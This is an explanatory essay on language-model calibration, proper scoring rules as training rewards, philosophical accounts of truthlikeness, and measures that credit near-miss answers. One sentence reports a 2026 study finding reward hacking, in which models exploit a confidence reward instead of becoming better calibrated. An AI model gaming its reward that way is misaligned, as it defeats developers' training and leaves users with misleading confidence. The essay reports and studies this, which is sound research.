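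The theory predicts that calibration can fail when a model reasons step by step, because it can't predict its answer in advance. Base models that reasoned before answering maths problems were miscalibrated, as predicted, but they were underconfident. On one set of problems, the most common answer was almost always right even when it made up only a modest share of the samples, much as a majority of independent judges is more reliable than a single judge.

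Calibration also depends on the kind of assistant training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral. The base model and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than a version trained further on people's preferences between responses. Moon found the same pattern on multiple-choice questions, where preference training increased overconfidence by an average of 9.3 percentage points across the four models. The chat format is a possible confound. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested assistants only in that format, so they could not separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training.

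A base model can be calibrated in its sampled answers and still be poorly calibrated when it states its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 for both an answer and a confidence. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.53 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models from the same family well calibrated, although on different questions.

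For recent assistants, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, measured stated confidence on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Guessing at random among the four options, and stating 25% each time, would give a Brier score of 0.1875. The results for 15 models included these:

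| Model or person | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer, with internet access | 0.105 |
| Random guessing at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than a random guesser who always states 25% confidence, because they were often confident and wrong. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. The random guesser is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.1875, rather than a perfect 0. The study tested no base models, so it shows only that some assistants can state their confidence fairly well, not how training affected this ability.

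### Training with scoring rules as rewards

If rewards for right answers encourage overconfidence, developers can reward calibrated confidence as well. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 to give an answer and a confidence, q, with this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best expected reward for giving it is p², so the most likely answer always has the highest expected reward. A model that gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states a confidence of 0% gets a reward of 0.

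Not every proper scoring rule has this advantage. The logarithmic score, which is based on surprisal, penalises confident mistakes without limit. These are the expected rewards when the model states its confidence accurately:

| Chance that the answer is right | With the Brier score | With the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

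Under the logarithmic score, a model whose best answer is only 50% likely to be right would score higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained one version of the model with the combined reward and another with a reward only for right answers, both on HotpotQA. They then tested them on that task and on six other sets of questions:

| Training reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Average calibration error on other sets |
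|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The version rewarded only for right answers had a calibration error of 0.37 and was wrong on 37% of the questions, as would be expected if its stated confidence was nearly always 100%. The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. On other questions it roughly halved the base model's error to 0.21, which is still large.

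Later work has extended the method and found problems with it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports reward hacking, in which models exploit the confidence reward instead of becoming better calibrated. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains models so that agreement among their sampled answers, rather than stated confidence, indicates correctness.

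Researchers have also trained models to follow stated thresholds, with mixed results. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 on when to answer at particular thresholds, but the model did not consistently follow thresholds that were not used in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) attributes earlier failures to rewards that lost information about the threshold or varied too much in size. It reports that a more stable reward gave strong calibration and fine control over when models abstain, across several model sizes.

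## What it would take to call one wrong answer less wrong than another

Most scores for language models' answers, including the Brier score, treat all wrong answers alike. Asked how many planets orbit the Sun, a model that answers 9 loses as many points as one that answers 9 billion. The right answer is 8, so most people would call 9 less wrong. Philosophers have tried since the 1960s to define this comparison, and statisticians have developed scores that take it into account.

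Asimov (1989), in *The Relativity of Wrong*, replied to a student who had written to him that scientists in every century turn out to be wrong. People who thought the Earth was flat were wrong, he answered, and so were people who thought it was a sphere, but the two mistakes were far from equal. He compared them by how much the Earth's surface curves:

| Shape | Curvature in inches per mile |
|---|---|
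| Flat | 0 |
| Sphere | 8 |
| Sphere slightly flattened at the poles | 7.973 to 8.027 |

The Earth is almost exactly a flattened sphere. A flat Earth differs from that shape by about 8 inches per mile, and a perfect sphere differs by less than 0.03 inches per mile.

This comparison works because every proposed shape has a curvature. In Asimov's arithmetic examples, 3.999 is a nearly right answer to 2 + 2, 17 is wrong, and "purple" is more wrong than 17. One can subtract to find that 3.999 is closer to 4 than 17 is, but one can't subtract purple from 4. Asimov also gave the example of 9 + 5 = 2, which is correct on a clock because five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. So comparing wrong answers depends on what kind of answer the question calls for and how one measures the distance between answers.

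### Popper's definition and why it fails

Philosophers use the term "truthlikeness" for closeness to the whole truth. It differs from probability, since "There are 9 planets or there are not" is certain to be true but gives no information about the number, while "There are 9 planets" is false but close to the truth.

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed the first definition of closeness to the truth in the early 1960s to explain how science could progress through a series of false theories. Under his definition, as summarized in Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), theory A is at least as close to the truth as theory B if A implies every truth that B implies, and B implies every falsehood that A implies. A is closer if it also implies a truth that B does not, or avoids a falsehood that B implies.

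In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is ever closer to the truth than another. Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, set out the proof in general terms. It also works for the planets, with "There are exactly 9" as theory A and "There are exactly 9 billion" as theory B:

1. A implies a truth that B does not, such as "There are fewer than 100 planets." But A then also implies "There are exactly 9 planets, and fewer than 100." This is false, and B does not imply it. The extra truth has brought an extra falsehood with it.
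2. B implies a falsehood that A does not, such as "There are more than a million planets." B therefore also implies "If there are exactly 9 planets, there are more than a million." In standard logic this is true, because its first half is false. A does not imply it, since A would then imply that there are more than a million planets. By avoiding the falsehood, A has lost a truth.

The same steps work for any two false theories. Popper responded that the idea of truthlikeness did not need a precise definition.

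Counting only the truths that a theory implies, which also tempted him, fails too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains that "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" implies everything that "There are nine planets" implies and more, so it would count as closer to the truth. By this measure, adding another false claim to a false theory could improve it.

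### Similarity between possible situations

Tichý suggested comparing the situation a theory describes with the actual one. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather contains one mistake, and a forecast of cold, dry and still weather contains three.

Many statements fit several situations. "It is hot and rainy" leaves out the wind, so it fits both a windy day, which has no mistakes, and a still day, which has one. One simple rule averages the mistakes over all the situations that fit:

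| Forecast | True or false | Mistakes in the situations that fit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and rainy | true | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy and still | false | 1 | 1.0 |
| Either hot or not | true | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Cold and dry | false | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | false | 3 | 3.0 |

This rule ranks a detailed forecast with one mistake above an empty truth, which Popper's definition could not do.

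Other rules give different rankings. The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed counting the mistakes in each situation a statement allows, then averaging the smallest count with the sum of all the counts. This gives precise statements some credit for ruling things out. "Cold and dry" then scores (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5, and "cold, dry and still" scores (3 + 3) / 2 = 3, so the forecast that is wrong about everything ranks closer to the truth than the one that leaves out the wind. Critics of the approach argue that there is no objective way to choose between such rules. The difficulty matters less for a question with one definite answer, because each answer then describes only one situation.

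### Miller's objection

Miller raised a deeper problem, which is that the number of mistakes depends on the words one uses to describe the weather. He defined two new words. Weather is "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Someone could describe every kind of weather with "hot", "minnesotan" and "arizonan" instead of "hot", "rainy" and "windy". The actual weather is then hot, minnesotan and arizonan, and the ranking of the forecasts reverses:

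| Forecast | Mistakes in the usual words | The same forecast in the new words | Mistakes in the new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The new words' complicated definitions are not a reason to reject them, because someone who grew up with those words could define "rainy" as "either hot and minnesotan or cold and not minnesotan".

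The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. The first is that some properties are real features of the world and others are artificial groupings. Rain, for example, has effects of its own, whereas hot rainy days and cold dry days have little in common. On this view, people must find out which properties are real before they can measure closeness to the truth, though scientific evidence about causes may help. The second reply is that the two vocabularies describe different possibilities, because a possibility is partly defined by which others are close to it. But then two groups of forecasters could respond to the same evidence, each in its own vocabulary, and one would be close to the truth while the other was far from it.

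Neither reply gives a ranking that everyone has to accept, but a weaker answer may be enough for practical purposes. A farmer who asks about the weather cares about rain, not about whether the day is minnesotan, so the usual count is right for the farmer.

Numbers have a milder version of the problem. If the true answer is 8, 1 is closer than 16 by subtraction, because it is off by 7 rather than 8. But 16 is closer by ratio, because it is too large by a factor of 2, while 1 is too small by a factor of 8. Subtraction suits a count of chairs for a dinner, while ratios may suit an estimate of the number of bacteria in a sample.

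### Two calibrated models with different mistakes

Once an evaluator has chosen a distance, a score can use it. Suppose the true answer is 8, and two models spread their probability like this:

| | Probability of 8 | Probability of another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.7 for 9 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.7 for 80 |

The Brier score for several possible answers adds up the squared differences between each answer's probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. For both models it is (1 − 0.3)² + (0 − 0.7)² = 0.98. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the true answer, so it is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, for both.

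Calibration cannot distinguish the models either. Both could be perfectly calibrated over many such questions, even though model A is off by 1 when its favoured answer is wrong and model B is off by 72.

Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss a score that does separate them, the continuous ranked probability score. Weather forecasters use it for quantities such as rainfall. In the version where lower is better, the formula is:

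score = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the true answer, and X and X′ are two answers drawn independently at random with the model's probabilities. E means the average over these draws. The first term is the average distance from the truth, and the second is half the average distance between two of the model's answers.

| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the truth | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 72 = 50.4 |
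| Average distance between two draws | 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.42 | 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 72 = 30.24 |
| Half of that | 0.21 | 15.12 |
| Score | 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 | 50.4 − 15.12 = 35.28 |

The second row has a factor of 2 because two draws can differ in two ways, with 8 first or 8 second. If a model puts all its probability on one answer, the second term is zero and the score is the size of the error, which is 1 for an answer of 9 and 72 for an answer of 80.

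It may seem odd to subtract anything from the average distance, but without the subtraction a model could improve its expected score by exaggerating. Suppose that model A's probabilities are correct, so that the answer really is 9 in 70% of such cases and 8 in the rest:

| What the model reports | Expected distance alone | Expected full score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for 8 and 0.7 for 9 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
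| Certainty that it is 9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A falsely certain report scores better on distance alone, but an accurate report scores better under the full formula, as a proper scoring rule requires. Forecasts of yes–no events have the same problem. According to *Proper Scoring Rules*, if the penalty is the plain difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who thinks an event is more likely than not does best by giving it 100%.

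The score can also be read as a sum of Brier scores for the yes–no questions "Is the answer at most n?", with one question for each whole number n. Model A gives "at most 8" a probability of only 0.3, although the statement is true, so its penalty is 0.7² = 0.49. It has no penalty for any other n. Model B has the same penalty for each of the 72 whole numbers from 8 to 79, for a total of 72 × 0.49 = 35.28.

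This interpretation bears on an old dispute about whether ordinary scores already account for closeness. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that they do if one scores all of a person's beliefs, because someone who believes that the Earth's orbit is an ellipse will believe many more truths than someone who believes that it is a circle. Graham Oddie, a co-author of the encyclopedia's entry, replied that this doesn't work if every possible statement counts equally, because any two complete but false answers then imply equally many truths, much as in the proof against Popper. The continuous ranked probability score avoids the difficulty by counting only the "at most" statements.

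Not everyone agrees that near misses deserve credit. Gneiting and Raftery quote the statistician José Bernardo, who held that only the probability a scientist gives to a small interval around the true value should count, but they note that atmospheric scientists have argued otherwise. Whether a near miss deserves credit seems to depend on how the answer is used. If 8 millimetres of rain fall, a town that expected 9 has prepared well, while a town that expected 80 may have evacuated people unnecessarily. But a phone number with one wrong digit is no more useful than a phone number with five wrong digits.

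### Near misses and honest probabilities

Oddie also proved that, under weak assumptions, proper scores conflict with a principle he calls Proximity. Suppose someone spreads their confidence over several false answers, then moves all of it to the false answer closest to the truth. Proximity requires that this not make their score worse.

The continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better, can get worse when a model moves probability from one wrong answer to another that is closer to the truth. Suppose the truth is 8 and the model is split evenly between 6 and 9. The average distance from the truth is 1.5, and the average distance between two independent draws is also 1.5. The score is the first distance minus half the second, which is 0.75. If the model moves all its probability to 9, the score rises to 1.

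Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, argues that Proximity is false and that closeness is only one part of accuracy. A person who becomes certain of a false answer commits too much to it, even if the answer is fairly good. That seems right for language models, since a model that is certain of 9 gives its user no reason to check. Developers who use scores as training rewards also have a practical reason to keep them proper.

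Dunn proposes scoring many statements separately and giving more weight to those that the person asking cares about. In one of his examples, the weather will be both rainy and windy. A forecaster gives this a probability of 0.1, and gives 0.3 each to rain alone, wind alone and neither. The forecaster then rules out "neither" and raises the other three in proportion. Confidence in rain and confidence in wind each rise from 0.4 to 0.57, but confidence that rain and wind will come together or not at all falls from 0.4 to 0.14. Someone who cares about rain and wind separately should call the new forecast more accurate, and someone who cares about whether they coincide should call it less accurate. Dunn's weights make explicit that the ranking depends on what the person asking cares about, which partly answers Miller, but they don't give a ranking that is independent of anyone's interests.

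### Comparing answers before the truth is known

All these calculations use the true answer, which a chatbot user usually doesn't have. The encyclopedia's entry describes a way to estimate closeness without it, by averaging an answer's distance from every possible truth, weighted by how probable each possible truth is.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the answer 1, and 0.3 each to 9 and 10:

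| Answer given | Probability that it is right | Expected distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.1 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.9 |

The answer 1 is the most likely to be exactly right, but 9 has the smallest expected error. A model could therefore predict that 9 is probably less wrong than 1. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the model's probabilities, so the comparison requires calibration, but calibration alone is not enough.

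### The answer "yesterday"

Suppose a third model gives 0.3 to 8 and 0.7 to "yesterday". Its Brier score is 0.98 and its logarithmic score is 1.20, the same as for models A and B, because both scores depend only on the probabilities and on which answer was right. The continuous ranked probability score is undefined, because there is no defined distance between "yesterday" and 8.

An evaluator could invent a distance between "yesterday" and the numbers. If it were 1,000 for every number, the model's 0.49 probability of answering "yesterday" would give it a score of 0.49 × 1,000 = 490. But the answer 9 billion would then be far worse than "yesterday", and a larger distance would only raise how far off a number must be to rank below "yesterday". An infinite distance would rank every number above "yesterday", but language models normally give some tiny probability to every string, so every model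 would have an infinite score.

A simpler rule, which fits Asimov's remark about purple, is to rank all sensible answers above all senseless ones, but it would need a justification because people could reasonably choose the opposite. If a nurse asks a model for a dose in milligrams and the right answer is 8, the answer 80 might kill the patient, while "yesterday" would only make the nurse ask again. A column in Scientific American similarly treats "wronger than wrong" as worse than "not even wrong", though it uses "not even wrong" for untestable ideas rather than category mistakes.

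It is better to check whether an answer makes sense before measuring how far it is from the correct one. For "The number of planets is yesterday", there is no distance to measure, because yesterday is not a number. On Ryle's view, the sentence is neither true nor false, so the Brier score can't be used either, since there is no truth value to compare with the model's probability. On Magidor's view, the sentence is false, so the Brier score can still be used.

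The check has to cover the question too. If someone asks how many kilometres Riga is from yesterday, "300" is a valid number, but there is no true answer to compare it with. One solution would be to ask the model for the probability that the question has an answer and, assuming it does, a probability distribution over possible answers. An evaluator could give the probability a Brier score and, when a true answer exists, add the continuous ranked probability score for the distribution. Under this rule, a model would get its best expected score by reporting both accurately.

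### Language models as judges of wrong answers

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether language models can tell which of two wrong answers is less wrong. They had Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each answer questions ten times, threw out the correct answers, and asked the same three models to compare the remaining answers in pairs. For each of four tasks, they chose a measure to stand in for how close an answer really was to being correct. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

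| Task | Less wrong means | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fill three blanks in a set of linked facts | More blanks are right | 57.8% |
| Write a person's biography | Retrieved Wikipedia passages support a larger share of its facts | 56.0% |
| Find the shortest path through a network | The path's length is closer to the shortest | 54.0% |
| Answer a multiple-choice question about everyday life | Another model, Vera, rates the answer as more plausible | 52.2% |

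The average across all tasks and methods was 55.3%. Some of the measures are better than others. Path length gives a real distance, and counting blanks works like counting mistakes about the weather. But in the last task, a model that disagreed with Vera might have been right.

Yao and colleagues compared several ways of ranking the answers. Preferring the longer answer was slightly worse than guessing. Preferring the answer with the higher string probability was right about 55% of the time, even when they kept only the pairs with the largest differences. String probability therefore gave little information about how wrong an answer was, at least for these models and tasks. When a model compared two answers directly, its choice often depended on which came first, so the researchers asked again in the opposite order and dropped inconsistent choices.

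The best method was to have GPT-4o grade both answers in a pair from 0 to 5 and prefer the one with the higher grade. On the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps between grades, this method was right 70.9% of the time. When the researchers kept half the pairs, accuracy fell to 64.1%. On the task with three blanks, GPT-4o correctly ranked 79% of Llama's wrong answers and 84% of GPT-3.5's, but only 40% of its own. More recent models may do better, since models that were more accurate on a task were also generally better at ranking wrong answers to it.

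The researchers then trained Llama on 4,000 pairs of wrong answers, rewarding it for preferring the one ranked as less wrong. On average across the tasks and ranking methods:

- The remaining wrong answers moved closer to the truth by 0.074, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The share of right answers rose by 4.5 percentage points, although the training pairs contained no right answers.
- The calibration error fell by 0.044.

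The share of right answers rose most on the shortest-path task, from 14.2% to 30.3% with one set of rankings. Training on pairs of a right and a wrong answer usually raised accuracy more, so the method is mainly useful where nobody has the right answers.

It isn't clear that Llama improved because it learned to recognise degrees of error. More accurate rankings led to only slightly closer answers and had no significant relation to how many answers became right. On the shortest-path task, training on the measured path lengths raised the share of right answers to at most 22.6%, less than training on GPT-4o's imperfect grades did. Training on the grades may have reinforced something else that helps, such as careful working. Llama's wrong answers also became much closer to the truth on a related task it wasn't trained on, finding the maximum flow through a network, but the share of right answers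 hardly changed.

The study ranked only wrong answers to questions that made sense, and it had no category for senseless answers. It therefore tested whether models can judge how far a wrong answer is from the correct one, but not whether they can tell if an answer makes sense, which has to be checked first.

### Numbers, dates, places and open-ended claims

A calibrated statement that one wrong answer is less wrong than another has five requirements. For some kinds of question, most of them are easy to meet:

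| Requirement | Numbers | Dates | Places | Open-ended claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check for sense | Is it a number in a suitable unit? | Is it a date in the calendar? | Is it a place on the map? | No reliable general test |
| A space of possible answers | The number line | The calendar | Points on the Earth | No complete list |
| A justified distance | Difference or ratio | Days | Kilometres | Depends on which features count |
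| Calibrated probabilities | Possible to test | Possible to test | Possible to test | Hard to test without dividing up the claim |
| A proper score that uses the distance | Continuous ranked probability score | The same, counting in days | Energy score | Only after someone chooses statements and weights |

Gneiting and Raftery describe the energy score, which replaces the difference between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two points. To score answers about places, an evaluator could treat each place as a point in three-dimensional space and measure straight through the Earth, which ranks places in the same order as distance along the surface. A model that puts Riga where Tallinn is would be off by about 280 kilometres, compared with more than 3,000 if it put Riga where Lisbon is.

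Any measure of distance between a wrong answer and the right one still needs a justification, because how much an error matters depends on what the answer is for. "Riga is located in Estonia" is closer than "Riga is located in Portugal" for someone planning a train journey, but both are equally useless to someone who needs to know which country's courts to write to. A history student who dates a battle one year too late has made a smaller mistake than one who is a century out, but when DeepSeek-V3 guessed Adam Kalai's birthday, a date one day off would have been little help to anyone sending a card. Birthdays also repeat every year, so 31 December and 1 January are one day apart, and an evaluator would have to measure the distance around a circle, as Asimov did with the clock.

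Scores for different questions can also be hard to combine. The continuous ranked probability score has the same unit as the answer, so an average over counts of planets and distances in kilometres would mean little. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) introduced a scale-independent version for experts' forecasts.

The requirement of calibrated probabilities is only partly met, even for numbers. An evaluator can sample many answers from a model and use them as the random draws in the formula. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated in their sampled answers, but they checked how often the most common answer was right, not how far off the others were. A model could pass their test and still make mistakes that are ten times too large, as model B does.

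For open-ended claims, the usual approach is to divide a text into separate facts and count how many are right, as Yao and colleagues did with biographies. The count depends on how one divides the text. "She was born in Riga in 1950" could be one fact or two, so a wrong year could make it entirely wrong or half wrong. Counting facts also gives a wrong birth year the same weight as a false claim that the person went to prison for murder. Dunn's weights could correct this, but someone would have to choose them for every subject, and readers might disagree with the choices. The approach also assumes that each piece makes sense. Before counting a sentence such as "Her childhood was located in yesterday", the evaluator would have to decide whether it is a metaphor, a false statement or nonsense.
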